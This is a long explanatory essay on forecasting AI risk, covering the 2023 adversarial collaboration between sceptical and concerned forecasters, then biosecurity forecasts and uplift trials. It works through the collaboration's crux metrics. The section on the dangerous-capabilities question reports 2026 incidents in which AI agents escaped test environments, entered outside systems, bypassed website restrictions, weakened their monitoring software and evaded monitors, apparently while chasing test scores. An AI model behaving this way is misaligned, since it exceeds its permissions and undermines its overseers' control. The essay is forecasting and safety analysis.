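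Karger suggests using the tournament's figures to test how much a decision depends on them. If a policy looks worthwhile at both 0.3% and 3%, nobody has to choose between the two groups' estimates, but other decisions do require that choice. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster scientific progress against the danger of engineered pandemics, and treats the tournament as the best available source on that danger. The paper's results differ greatly depending on whether it uses the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'.

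## The adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters

An *adversarial collaboration* is a joint study by people who disagree, designed to find what evidence would settle their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants. It did so partly in response to critics of its 2022 tournament, who thought the two sides had barely engaged with each other.

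Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have understood each other's arguments, or they might disagree about what will happen by 2030, about what will happen in the longer run, or about matters much broader than AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

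### Eight weeks of argument

In the tournament, all the sceptics had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. They began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series arguing that this could be the most important century in history. They also questioned AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

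Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls, and most of the remaining debate took place on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
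|---|---|---|
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Concerned median ÷ sceptics' median | 250 | 167 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Individuals didn't clearly move closer together. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, but the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Among the concerned, the range narrowed from 4–65% to 2.4–55%, but the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest rose from 16 to 23.

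Much of the change in estimates had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited government or public responses to AI risk. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, the largest fall in percentage points.

One sceptic realised they had about an even chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward, and concluded, as a consistent Bayesian should, that it must already be too low. Another doubled a very low forecast because most of the other forecasts were higher.

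### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the collaboration, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Concerned participants reported that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone would be hard. Sceptics listed the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless as the best arguments for concern.

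A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

The sceptics also had the extra reading and spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned forecasters, so the study mainly tested whether the case for concern would persuade sceptics who studied it properly. Their median rose by at most 0.02 percentage points. The study provides less evidence about how concerned people would respond to studying sceptical arguments for as long. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in one chapter and "strong" in the conclusion, and "moderate" seems more accurate.

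### Two ways to score a crux

If the two sides disagree because they expect different things to happen by 2030, their answers to the right questions about 2030 should show it. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into precise questions. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more.

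For each crux (C), participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of the catastrophe (U) if it was. The researchers then calculated the probability that each participant must assign to U if the answer was no.

*Value of information* (VOI) measures how much one person expects to learn about U from the answer:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

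D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. It is zero when p and q are equal. Logarithms are base 10.

In one of the study's examples, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that the question resolves yes at 35%. A yes would raise her risk estimate to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. D is about 0.0080 for a yes and 0.0027 for a no, so the VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a VOI of 0.217, the maximum possible. The question's VOI is about 2% of that, which was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

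*Value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much closer the answer should bring two people. It starts from their disagreement, J, which adds the divergence in both directions. With a and b as the two estimates, this simplifies to

J = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

J is thus the gap in percentage points multiplied by the gap in log-odds, so it combines the two scales. The VOD is the expected fall in J:

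VOD = J now − [c × J if yes + (1 − c) × J if no]

Here c is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes. The researchers multiply the two odds, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability. A positive VOD indicates a *convergent* crux, which should reduce the disagreement, and a negative one indicates a *divergent* crux.

### Why each side's best cruxes left the other unmoved

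The table gives median answers for some of the questions, so figures in the same row may come from different people.

| Crux, by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned / sceptics | Concerned risk estimate: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
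| Evaluators find AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median estimate of AI risk reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
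| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

For each side, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether like-minded people would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the alignment researchers' views said that a change in those views would make no difference. One, whom the study calls Gus, said that these researchers' reasoning hadn't been convincing so far, so a change of mind wouldn't be convincing by itself. It would depend on their reasons.

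The other differences follow from where each side sees the main obstacle to catastrophe. Many sceptics doubted that anything could kill everyone, so the arrival of a technology that could would change their forecasts. It would not change the median concerned participant's forecast, presumably because they already expected a far more capable AI to find a way. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the median concerned estimate to 2% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. That question was also flawed because a panel chosen by the concerned side would decide whether the solution counted.

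The sceptics' low starting point limits how much they can expect the answer to any question to change their forecasts. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. Even so, at least half the concerned participants had a question worth 5% as much as a perfect oracle, and at least half the sceptics had one worth nearly 10%, though the two groups' questions were different.

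Ordinary capability results made poor cruxes. The two sides gave similar odds, 65% and 70%, that AI would reliably write long bug-free programs by 2030, and the median sceptic would not change their estimate of the risk if it happened. The condition in the mathematics question has probably already been met. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists of problems named in the question. A panel would still have to agree that the AI supplied the key pieces of the proof before the question could formally resolve as yes.

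The sceptics had considered this twice as likely as the concerned group had. According to the forecasts both groups made in 2023, a yes should leave the median sceptic at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, so even a major advance in AI should leave the gap between them about the same.

### The strongest convergent crux

Pairing every sceptic with every concerned participant gives 121 pairs. For 49 of them, some version of the question about dangerous capabilities would reduce their disagreement more than any other question. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

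The pair with the median result were Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned forecaster. Blake put the probability of a yes at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Their compromise probability of a yes is 22.2%, so the expected J is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. Before rounding, that is 5.35% below today's figure. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage reduction to the gap and report an expected fall from 22.7 points to 21.5. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7, a slightly smaller fall.

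Even that small fall depends on using the compromise probability, which neither person holds. The expected gap is 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5%, the same as today, and 20.9 points using Blake's 15%. Yael has no reason to expect convergence, because Blake's view would barely change whatever happened, while Blake expects Yael to become less concerned.

The best crux therefore narrows the disagreement mainly if the answer turns out to be no. If nobody finds these abilities by 2030, concerned participants will have seen years of progress without them and will worry somewhat less. If someone does find them, the gap between Blake and Yael would widen by almost eight points.

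A crux can have a larger effect when two people disagree more about it. Flint, a sceptic, put the chance of a yes at 1%, while Riley, who was concerned, put it at 55%. Learning the answer would be expected to remove about 23% of their disagreement. But again, nearly all of this convergence is expected from the sceptic's point of view, because only Riley's estimate would move much.

A positive finding would narrow the gap between the two groups much more when measured as a ratio. The concerned group's median was initially 250 times the sceptics'. The table's medians after a positive finding, 25% and 1%, would reduce that ratio to 25, but an appendix to the study gives 30.5% and 0.25%, a ratio of 122. With either set of figures, many sceptics would multiply their estimates, but most of the gap in percentage points would remain.

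The most divergent crux, whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates, has the same asymmetry. Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't, while a sceptic's estimate, already close to zero, wouldn't move either way. Riley therefore expects no change in the gap on average, but the sceptic expects it to widen because they thought the researchers were very unlikely to halve their estimates.

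### Where the dangerous-capabilities question stands in late 2026

The question is whether METR (called ARC Evals when the question was written) "or a project with similar objectives" will conclude by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art models have three abilities. The models must be able to "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", meaning workable plans to copy themselves without human help, and to "effectively acquire resources" on their own. They must also "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'", meaning outside a controlled environment. The evidence has to come from real-world conditions or a close simulation, and the evaluators decide what counts as effective.

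The third ability is probably the hardest, and two concerned participants, Zoe and Stella, thought so. Zoe's reason was that copies running on rented computers leave records people can trace. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought meeting one version of the requirement would take a team of human engineers.

During 2026, METR, OpenAI and Anthropic reported several incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions. Some agents escaped tests that were supposed to be isolated and entered other organisations' computer systems. Others worked around restrictions on real websites, or treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated test environments, more often evaded a monitor that had access only to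 their actions.

These findings are relevant to gaining resources and evading control, but they don't appear to be enough for a yes, which requires an evaluator to find all three abilities. A model that can get past a monitor might not survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

A related question, which may be closer to resolving yes, was whether developers would try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems after it showed power-seeking behaviour. Qualifying behaviours include hacking and getting around the developers' restrictions. The concerned group gave this a 30% chance by 2030 and the sceptics 5%. The behaviour seems to have occurred, but suspending a test or tightening its rules isn't clearly an attempt to disable the system.

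Nobody appears to have asked the 22 participants about the incidents, but their explanations from 2023 suggest how each side would interpret them. James, a sceptic, thought that even a yes on the main question might mean little, because the abilities might be barely present and do no harm, and people would probably respond with stronger safeguards. Sceptics can make similar arguments about the 2026 incidents. METR concluded that the agents in one large incident mainly seemed to be trying to learn how their test was scored, a far more limited aim than defeating humanity. Companies also responded. Anthropic, for example, suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

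Concerned participants can answer that they expected harmless goals like an interest in test scores to lead an agent to seize access and resources. They can add that safeguards came after the event and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report one of the incidents.

Some participants' comments make the incidents harder to explain away. Blake saw the main question as a test of whether evaluators could pressure a model into bad behaviour, and said a yes would be far less likely if the model had to act unprompted in the wild, yet much of what happened in 2026 was unprompted. On the other side, Ume would have lowered a forecast from 60% to 3% after a yes, reasoning that only a well-behaved system would openly demonstrate such abilities. The incidents offer little of that reassurance, because they were accidents that companies had to investigate afterwards.

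The incidents are some evidence for the concerned side, because it expected this kind of behaviour more than the sceptics did. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone would permanently lose control of AI, which both sides would still have to judge from their own causal models.

### Agreement about the distant future

The third explanation, different long-term expectations, has more support. The sceptics gave powerful AI by 2100 a 90% probability, and the concerned group gave it 88%. But when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Three of the eleven sceptics said never.

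The sceptics' two answers are compatible because AI counted as "powerful" if a panel of economists judged that it beat people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought. Sceptics expected the last few percent to include important work. They also thought machines would take longer to master physical tasks, and gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI and then not use it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned group. Forecasters can therefore nearly agree about a capability and still expect very different things to follow from it.

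The groups were closest on a broad set of harms caused by AI: human extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. For comparison, the median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.

| When one of these harms first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
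| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies totals of 40% for the concerned forecasters and 30% for the sceptics. These totals are only rough, because medians of separate answers needn't sum to 100%. The sceptics' first three rows, for example, add up to about 40% rather than 30%.

Much of this apparent agreement comes from adding different harms together over a period that nobody knows how to forecast. Extinction before 2100 made up less than a hundredth of the sceptics' total and nearly half of the concerned group's. The sceptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned group to AI making life miserable without killing people. Still, the agreement shows that the sceptics weren't simply optimists about AI, and several considered their own estimates alarmingly high.

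The most informative question for the concerned group was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. If it did, ten of the 22 participants would raise their risk estimates, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them.

Two concerned participants would change their risk estimates in opposite directions after seeing such growth. Vincent would put the risk at 60% after such growth and 14% without it, because AI able to transform the economy would probably be able to do great harm. Stella would put it at 1% after such growth and 20% without it. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so Stella would take a yes to show that people had learned to control very powerful systems. Both reacted sensibly, but they had different views of what would cause the growth.

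### Worldviews, peers and motives

The remaining explanation is that the two sides disagree about broader matters, such as how quickly the world changes and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. The study's main evidence for this comes from participants' explanations of their forecasts and from their greater trust in people who already thought like them.

Readers of the institute's summary questioned whether this amounts to a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory because they can't draw their evidence from history. Either explanation could be true, and the study can't distinguish between them because it covered only AI. Rosenberg and colleagues propose testing the same people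 on other subjects.

Loyalty to peers could also explain why opinions barely moved. Someone whose friends and colleagues all worry about AI may suffer socially for becoming a sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated a change of mind among their peers as a sign of important new evidence, which would be reasonable. But both explanations predict the same answers to the study's questions.

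Motivated reasoning is another possible explanation for the disagreement. One reader argued that concerned forecasters have more at stake because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That is plausible, but superforecasters also have reputations to protect, which may include a reputation for resisting alarming stories. In any case, a side's motive for holding a view is poor evidence that the view is false.

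The case that the participants were rational to keep disagreeing is simpler. People who reason well can stay far apart when they start with very different priors and see little new evidence, as these participants did. They spent two months exchanging arguments that were mostly already public, and they saw few new facts about AI. The largest news of the period, the reaction to GPT-4, did move some of them.

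Scholars in other fields can be stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and about 41% said it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many came away with a better idea of when each side's theory applied.

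On this evidence, rational persistence is enough to explain most of the result, though there may also be some bias on both sides. Researchers could check for bias by asking participants again as the questions resolve, and comparing their views with what they wrote in 2023 that they would believe after each answer. A concerned participant would look biased if they had said they would worry less if nobody found dangerous capabilities by 2030, and then found a reason not to. So would a sceptic who explained away the discovery of such capabilities.

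But that check would work only if people can predict their own reactions, and the study gives some reason to doubt that they can. Concerned participants mostly said that particular AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet three lowered their estimates within weeks because of political and public attention to AI. When asked what their estimates would be if a series of increasingly deadly AI disasters occurred, the concerned group gave a median of 37% when they had ten minutes to think and 17% when they had an hour. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

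### What 22 people can show

The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly and could explain themselves well, so the size of the gap isn't a measure of how divided experts are in general. Because most of the sceptics were superforecasters, the study also can't separate attitudes to AI from the habits of two professional communities.

The ranking of the cruxes is fragile too. Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their participants many times to see which questions would still rank highest with a slightly different group. A few of the concerned group's best questions stayed near the top, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely due to chance. Four sets of answers to the sceptics' top question, on whether superforecasters would change their minds, were also excluded as inconsistent or implausible, more than for any other question.

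According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the published data for the study, the same person may have given a different starting estimate of overall risk from one crux to the next. Some of the apparent difference between two cruxes may therefore be due to when people answered.

The study also examined each crux alone. Several surprises together could move forecasters much further than any one of them, but the study didn't ask about combinations. Adding up the separate effects wouldn't work, because if AI evades shutdown, it is also more likely to write and release new AI without permission. The study found that the best single question would remove about 5% of the disagreement, but it doesn't show how much a decade of evidence might remove.

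## Biological risk forecasts before and after the test results

The participants in the 2023 collaboration said how various events by 2030 would change their estimates, and most of those events are still unresolved. In biology, forecasters have twice linked the risk of an epidemic to a test and seen the result within months. One was a written test of AI models, and the other was a laboratory trial with human volunteers.

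### A forecast about a virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, so those who did may not be typical of their fields.

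The forecasters also gave conditional forecasts for 13 possible AI capabilities. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong.

| Assumption | Experts' median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
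| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The median risk forecast was slightly higher for a high VCT score than for the influenza scenario, in which AI actually gives half of non-experts a dangerous skill. This is odd because a high score is only indirect evidence that AI could help people in a laboratory. The difference is small, medians of separate answers needn't be consistent, and a high score might also mean that AI could help trained biologists. Still, experts who expected a large inference gap would probably have given a much lower forecast for the test score.

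The institute's chart shows 95% confidence intervals for the medians. These indicate how precisely the survey estimated the middle answer, and they can be narrow even when individual experts disagree widely.

Most respondents expected AI to reach the VCT threshold after 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had reached it by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. METR (2026) notes that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. According to TIME, the forecasters didn't know that one of the study's authors had been testing AI systems on the VCT.

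### How far the estimates should have risen

For a consistent forecaster who gave the experts' median answers,

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × risk if AI falls short

where p is the probability that AI reaches the VCT threshold by early 2026, the date the survey specified. Even if there were no risk at all when AI fell short, p couldn't be higher than 20%. If p was 5%, the risk when AI fell short would be about 0.24%. Learning that AI had reached the threshold should therefore multiply this person's estimate by five, while learning that it hadn't should reduce the estimate by only a fifth.

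TIME's headline in July 2025 was "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". But the experts had said what they would think if AI reached the threshold, not what they thought of today's AI, and nobody had yet asked them again. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the same people whether their estimates had risen. It doesn't appear to have published the results, so we don't know whether the experts changed their estimates as they said they would.

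A rational forecaster could have raised their estimate to less than 1.5%, because a real event provides more information than the condition in a survey question. Some experts may have assumed that any AI able to match the best virologists by early 2026 would also be very good at guiding beginners or planning attacks. If they then decided that o3 wasn't very good at either, they had a reason to raise their estimates by less. They could also have expected AI companies and governments to respond with safeguards, which the experts thought would remove most of the extra risk in the influenza scenario.

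An expert who decided only after the result that the VCT had never mattered much would be harder to defend. If they had forecast that reaching the threshold would raise the risk fivefold, they would need to explain what they had since learned about the test or the model.

### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI's capabilities in biology, tested whether AI gives beginners practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. They turned off the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. For eight weeks, the volunteers worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory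 on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

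| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters' prediction | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists were furthest away. But the virologists' median forecasts implied the smallest proportional benefit from AI, so they may have been wrong mainly about how hard the work is for beginners. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

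The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people in the trial would succeed. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 people in that group would have been about one in a million.

The trial is much weaker evidence about whether AI helped at all, because it compares four successes out of 77 with five out of 76. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting far more people to succeed. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

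Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned comparison, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

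### How the forecasters changed their estimates

Parry and colleagues had also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Both laboratory accidents and attacks counted. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

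The direction of the change is fairly clear. If each person who changed their mind had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 26 to nine would happen in only about one in 170 surveys. This assumes that people changed their minds independently, but they may not have, because they had seen one another's forecasts.

The size of the change is less certain. The report's main text gives a starting median of 0.3% for all 77 forecasters, but a footnote implies that it was 0.2% for all 77 and 0.3% for the 65 who returned. If the footnote is right, leaving out 12 people changed the median by as much as the trial did.

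The 15 people who predicted the trial's results most accurately had started with estimates only slightly different from everyone else's, and they reacted to the results in much the same way. Six lowered their estimates, eight left them unchanged and one raised theirs. Their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. As in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on a short-range question did little to predict their views about a larger risk.

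It makes sense that a surprising result changed the forecasts only modestly, because beginners' laboratory skill is just one part of the risk. The forecasters gave some idea of how large they thought that part was by considering a possible repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median risk estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded while the internet-only rate stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded.

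A simple model fits these figures. Suppose a share s of the outbreak risk rises in proportion to beginners' success rate, and the rest comes from accidents, governments and trained biologists whom the AI doesn't affect. If the success rate rises by a factor of k, then

new risk ÷ old risk = 1 + s × (k − 1)

If a fivefold rise in success takes the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%, then s is about one third. If a tenfold rise takes it to 1.3%, s is about 37%. The forecasters therefore answered roughly as if a third of the risk depended on the skill the trial measured. Righetti's estimate for lone attackers is more sensitive to AI uplift, partly because it leaves out accidents and governments.

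Under the same model, learning that the success rate was about 5% rather than 27% would have reduced a 0.3% risk to about 0.12%. The median forecast fell only to 0.2%. One good reason for the smaller fall is that the outbreak question was about 2028, when people will have better AI models than those in the trial. The calculation is only a rough guide because it uses group medians.

### Why the range of estimates narrowed

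Before the trial, the middle half of the forecasters gave estimates between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues report that this range was substantially narrower in the second survey. Individual forecasts had moved closer together, which is stronger evidence of agreement than a shift in the median.

The trial may have caused some of the narrowing, because it measured how often beginners succeed with and without AI, which the forecasters had disagreed about. In METR's post on the trial, Righetti, one of its senior authors, writes that beginners' baseline ability had been a major point of disagreement. People who had expected AI to make many beginners capable of the work had the strongest reason to lower their estimates.

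But the trial alone probably can't explain why high forecasts fell and low ones rose. If everyone had cut their estimate by a third, the upper quartile would still have been 200 times the lower one. Someone who put the risk at 0.005% also had little reason to raise that estimate after learning that AI had helped less than expected. Seeing that most of the group thought an outbreak was far more likely could have given them a reason.

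The survey can't separate these causes because the forecasters both learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts before answering again. The 12 people who dropped out may also have had unusually high or low estimates. Some people who give an extreme answer to an unfamiliar question will also give a more ordinary one three months later, even without learning anything new.

Researchers could separate the effects of the trial's results and the group's forecasts by showing some forecasters only the results, showing others only the forecasts, and comparing both with people who saw neither. Splitting 65 people three ways would leave about 22 in each group, which is probably too few when estimates vary so much. A larger experiment would be worthwhile because forecasters who converge after seeing the trial's results are responding to new evidence about how useful AI is in the laboratory,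 while those who converge after seeing other people's forecasts are mostly responding to evidence that was already available.

### The baseline of 0.3% in both surveys

The first panel's experts had said their estimate would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached the VCT threshold, which it did in April 2025. Active Site approached the institute about forecasting the trial that August, after the threshold had been reached, but the new panel's median was also 0.3%. The matching figure doesn't by itself show that the experts ignored a result they had called important.

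However, the two panels were made up of different people. The 0.3% and 1.5% from the earlier survey are medians for experts, while superforecasters made up nearly two fifths of the later panel. Some members of the later panel may not have known about o3's result, and others may have assumed that safeguards would offset it. The later definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage even if they killed fewer than 100,000 people. That should have raised the later estimates, so the broader definition can't explain why they stayed at 0.3%.

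Chance differences between the samples probably aren't the whole explanation either. Since the later panel's upper quartile was 1%, at least three quarters of its members gave estimates below 1.5%. If the original experts raised their estimates as they had said they would, the later panel must have held quite different views about the risk.

The later panel predicted that models available in mid-2025, including o3, would more than double beginners' success rate, but its median estimate of outbreak risk was still only 0.3%. Its members seem to have thought that practical help for beginners would add less risk than the earlier experts' conditional forecasts implied. The earlier experts may therefore have overestimated how much a VCT score would change expert opinion, but only a second survey of the same people could show this.

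Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would do well on a virology test but overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Both mistakes could come from underestimating the inference gap.

### Evidence from newer models

The size of the gap depends on the task and the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, describes a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The Active Site trial can't rule out large benefits for people with this training.

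Laboratory trials are still rare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier ones, with only eight and ten participants. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for more than a year. AI companies released four leading models during the trial. Righetti recommends repeating such trials about every six months and using the results to check what benchmark scores mean.

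People who accepted the trial's result disagreed about why AI had helped so little. Some thought beginners lacked practical skills that nobody can learn from text, in which case better models might not help much. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested these explanations by examining the volunteers' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks.

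One task required volunteers to make a plan on the computer before starting the laboratory work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task. That made a lack of practical skill seem like the main obstacle. But according to the notebooks, only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate among people with a workable plan could therefore have been as high as 41% rather than 21%.

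Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. They conclude that a new trial might find more uplift. More uplift seems likely in planning. But even among the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed, so lack of practical skill was still a serious obstacle. Some of those who started with a bad plan would presumably have failed with a good one too.

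Newer tests haven't settled the matter. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a small trial in which beginners planned how to make a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's model Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because the trial compared two AI models, it couldn't measure how much either one helps beyond what people can find on the internet. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

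The same month, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from polished images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary lab work. A more realistic benchmark could reduce the inference gap, but it still measures what an AI agent can do rather than what a beginner can do with the agent's help.

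Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the organisation intends to repeat its trial. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the predictions for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a range that looks too narrow given how wrong the group had been about the first trial. If the true rate were 7%, the chance of ten or more successes among 77 people would be only about 4%.

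Repeating the test could also show whether the forecasters are consistent. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and the internet-only rate stayed near 5%, their median estimate of outbreak risk should rise to about 0.7%.

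## How expert panels have changed their estimates since 2025

The biology surveys covered one kind of outbreak. To find out whether experts are changing their minds about AI in general, researchers need to ask the same people the same question more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 partly for this purpose and plans to run it for three years.

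### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts whom policymakers would probably consult, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

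LEAP's surveys come out roughly once a month, each on a different theme, and the tenth closed in July 2026. The median expert spent 44 minutes per survey on the first three, while the median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on AI risk alone. LEAP's answers are therefore closer to considered first impressions.

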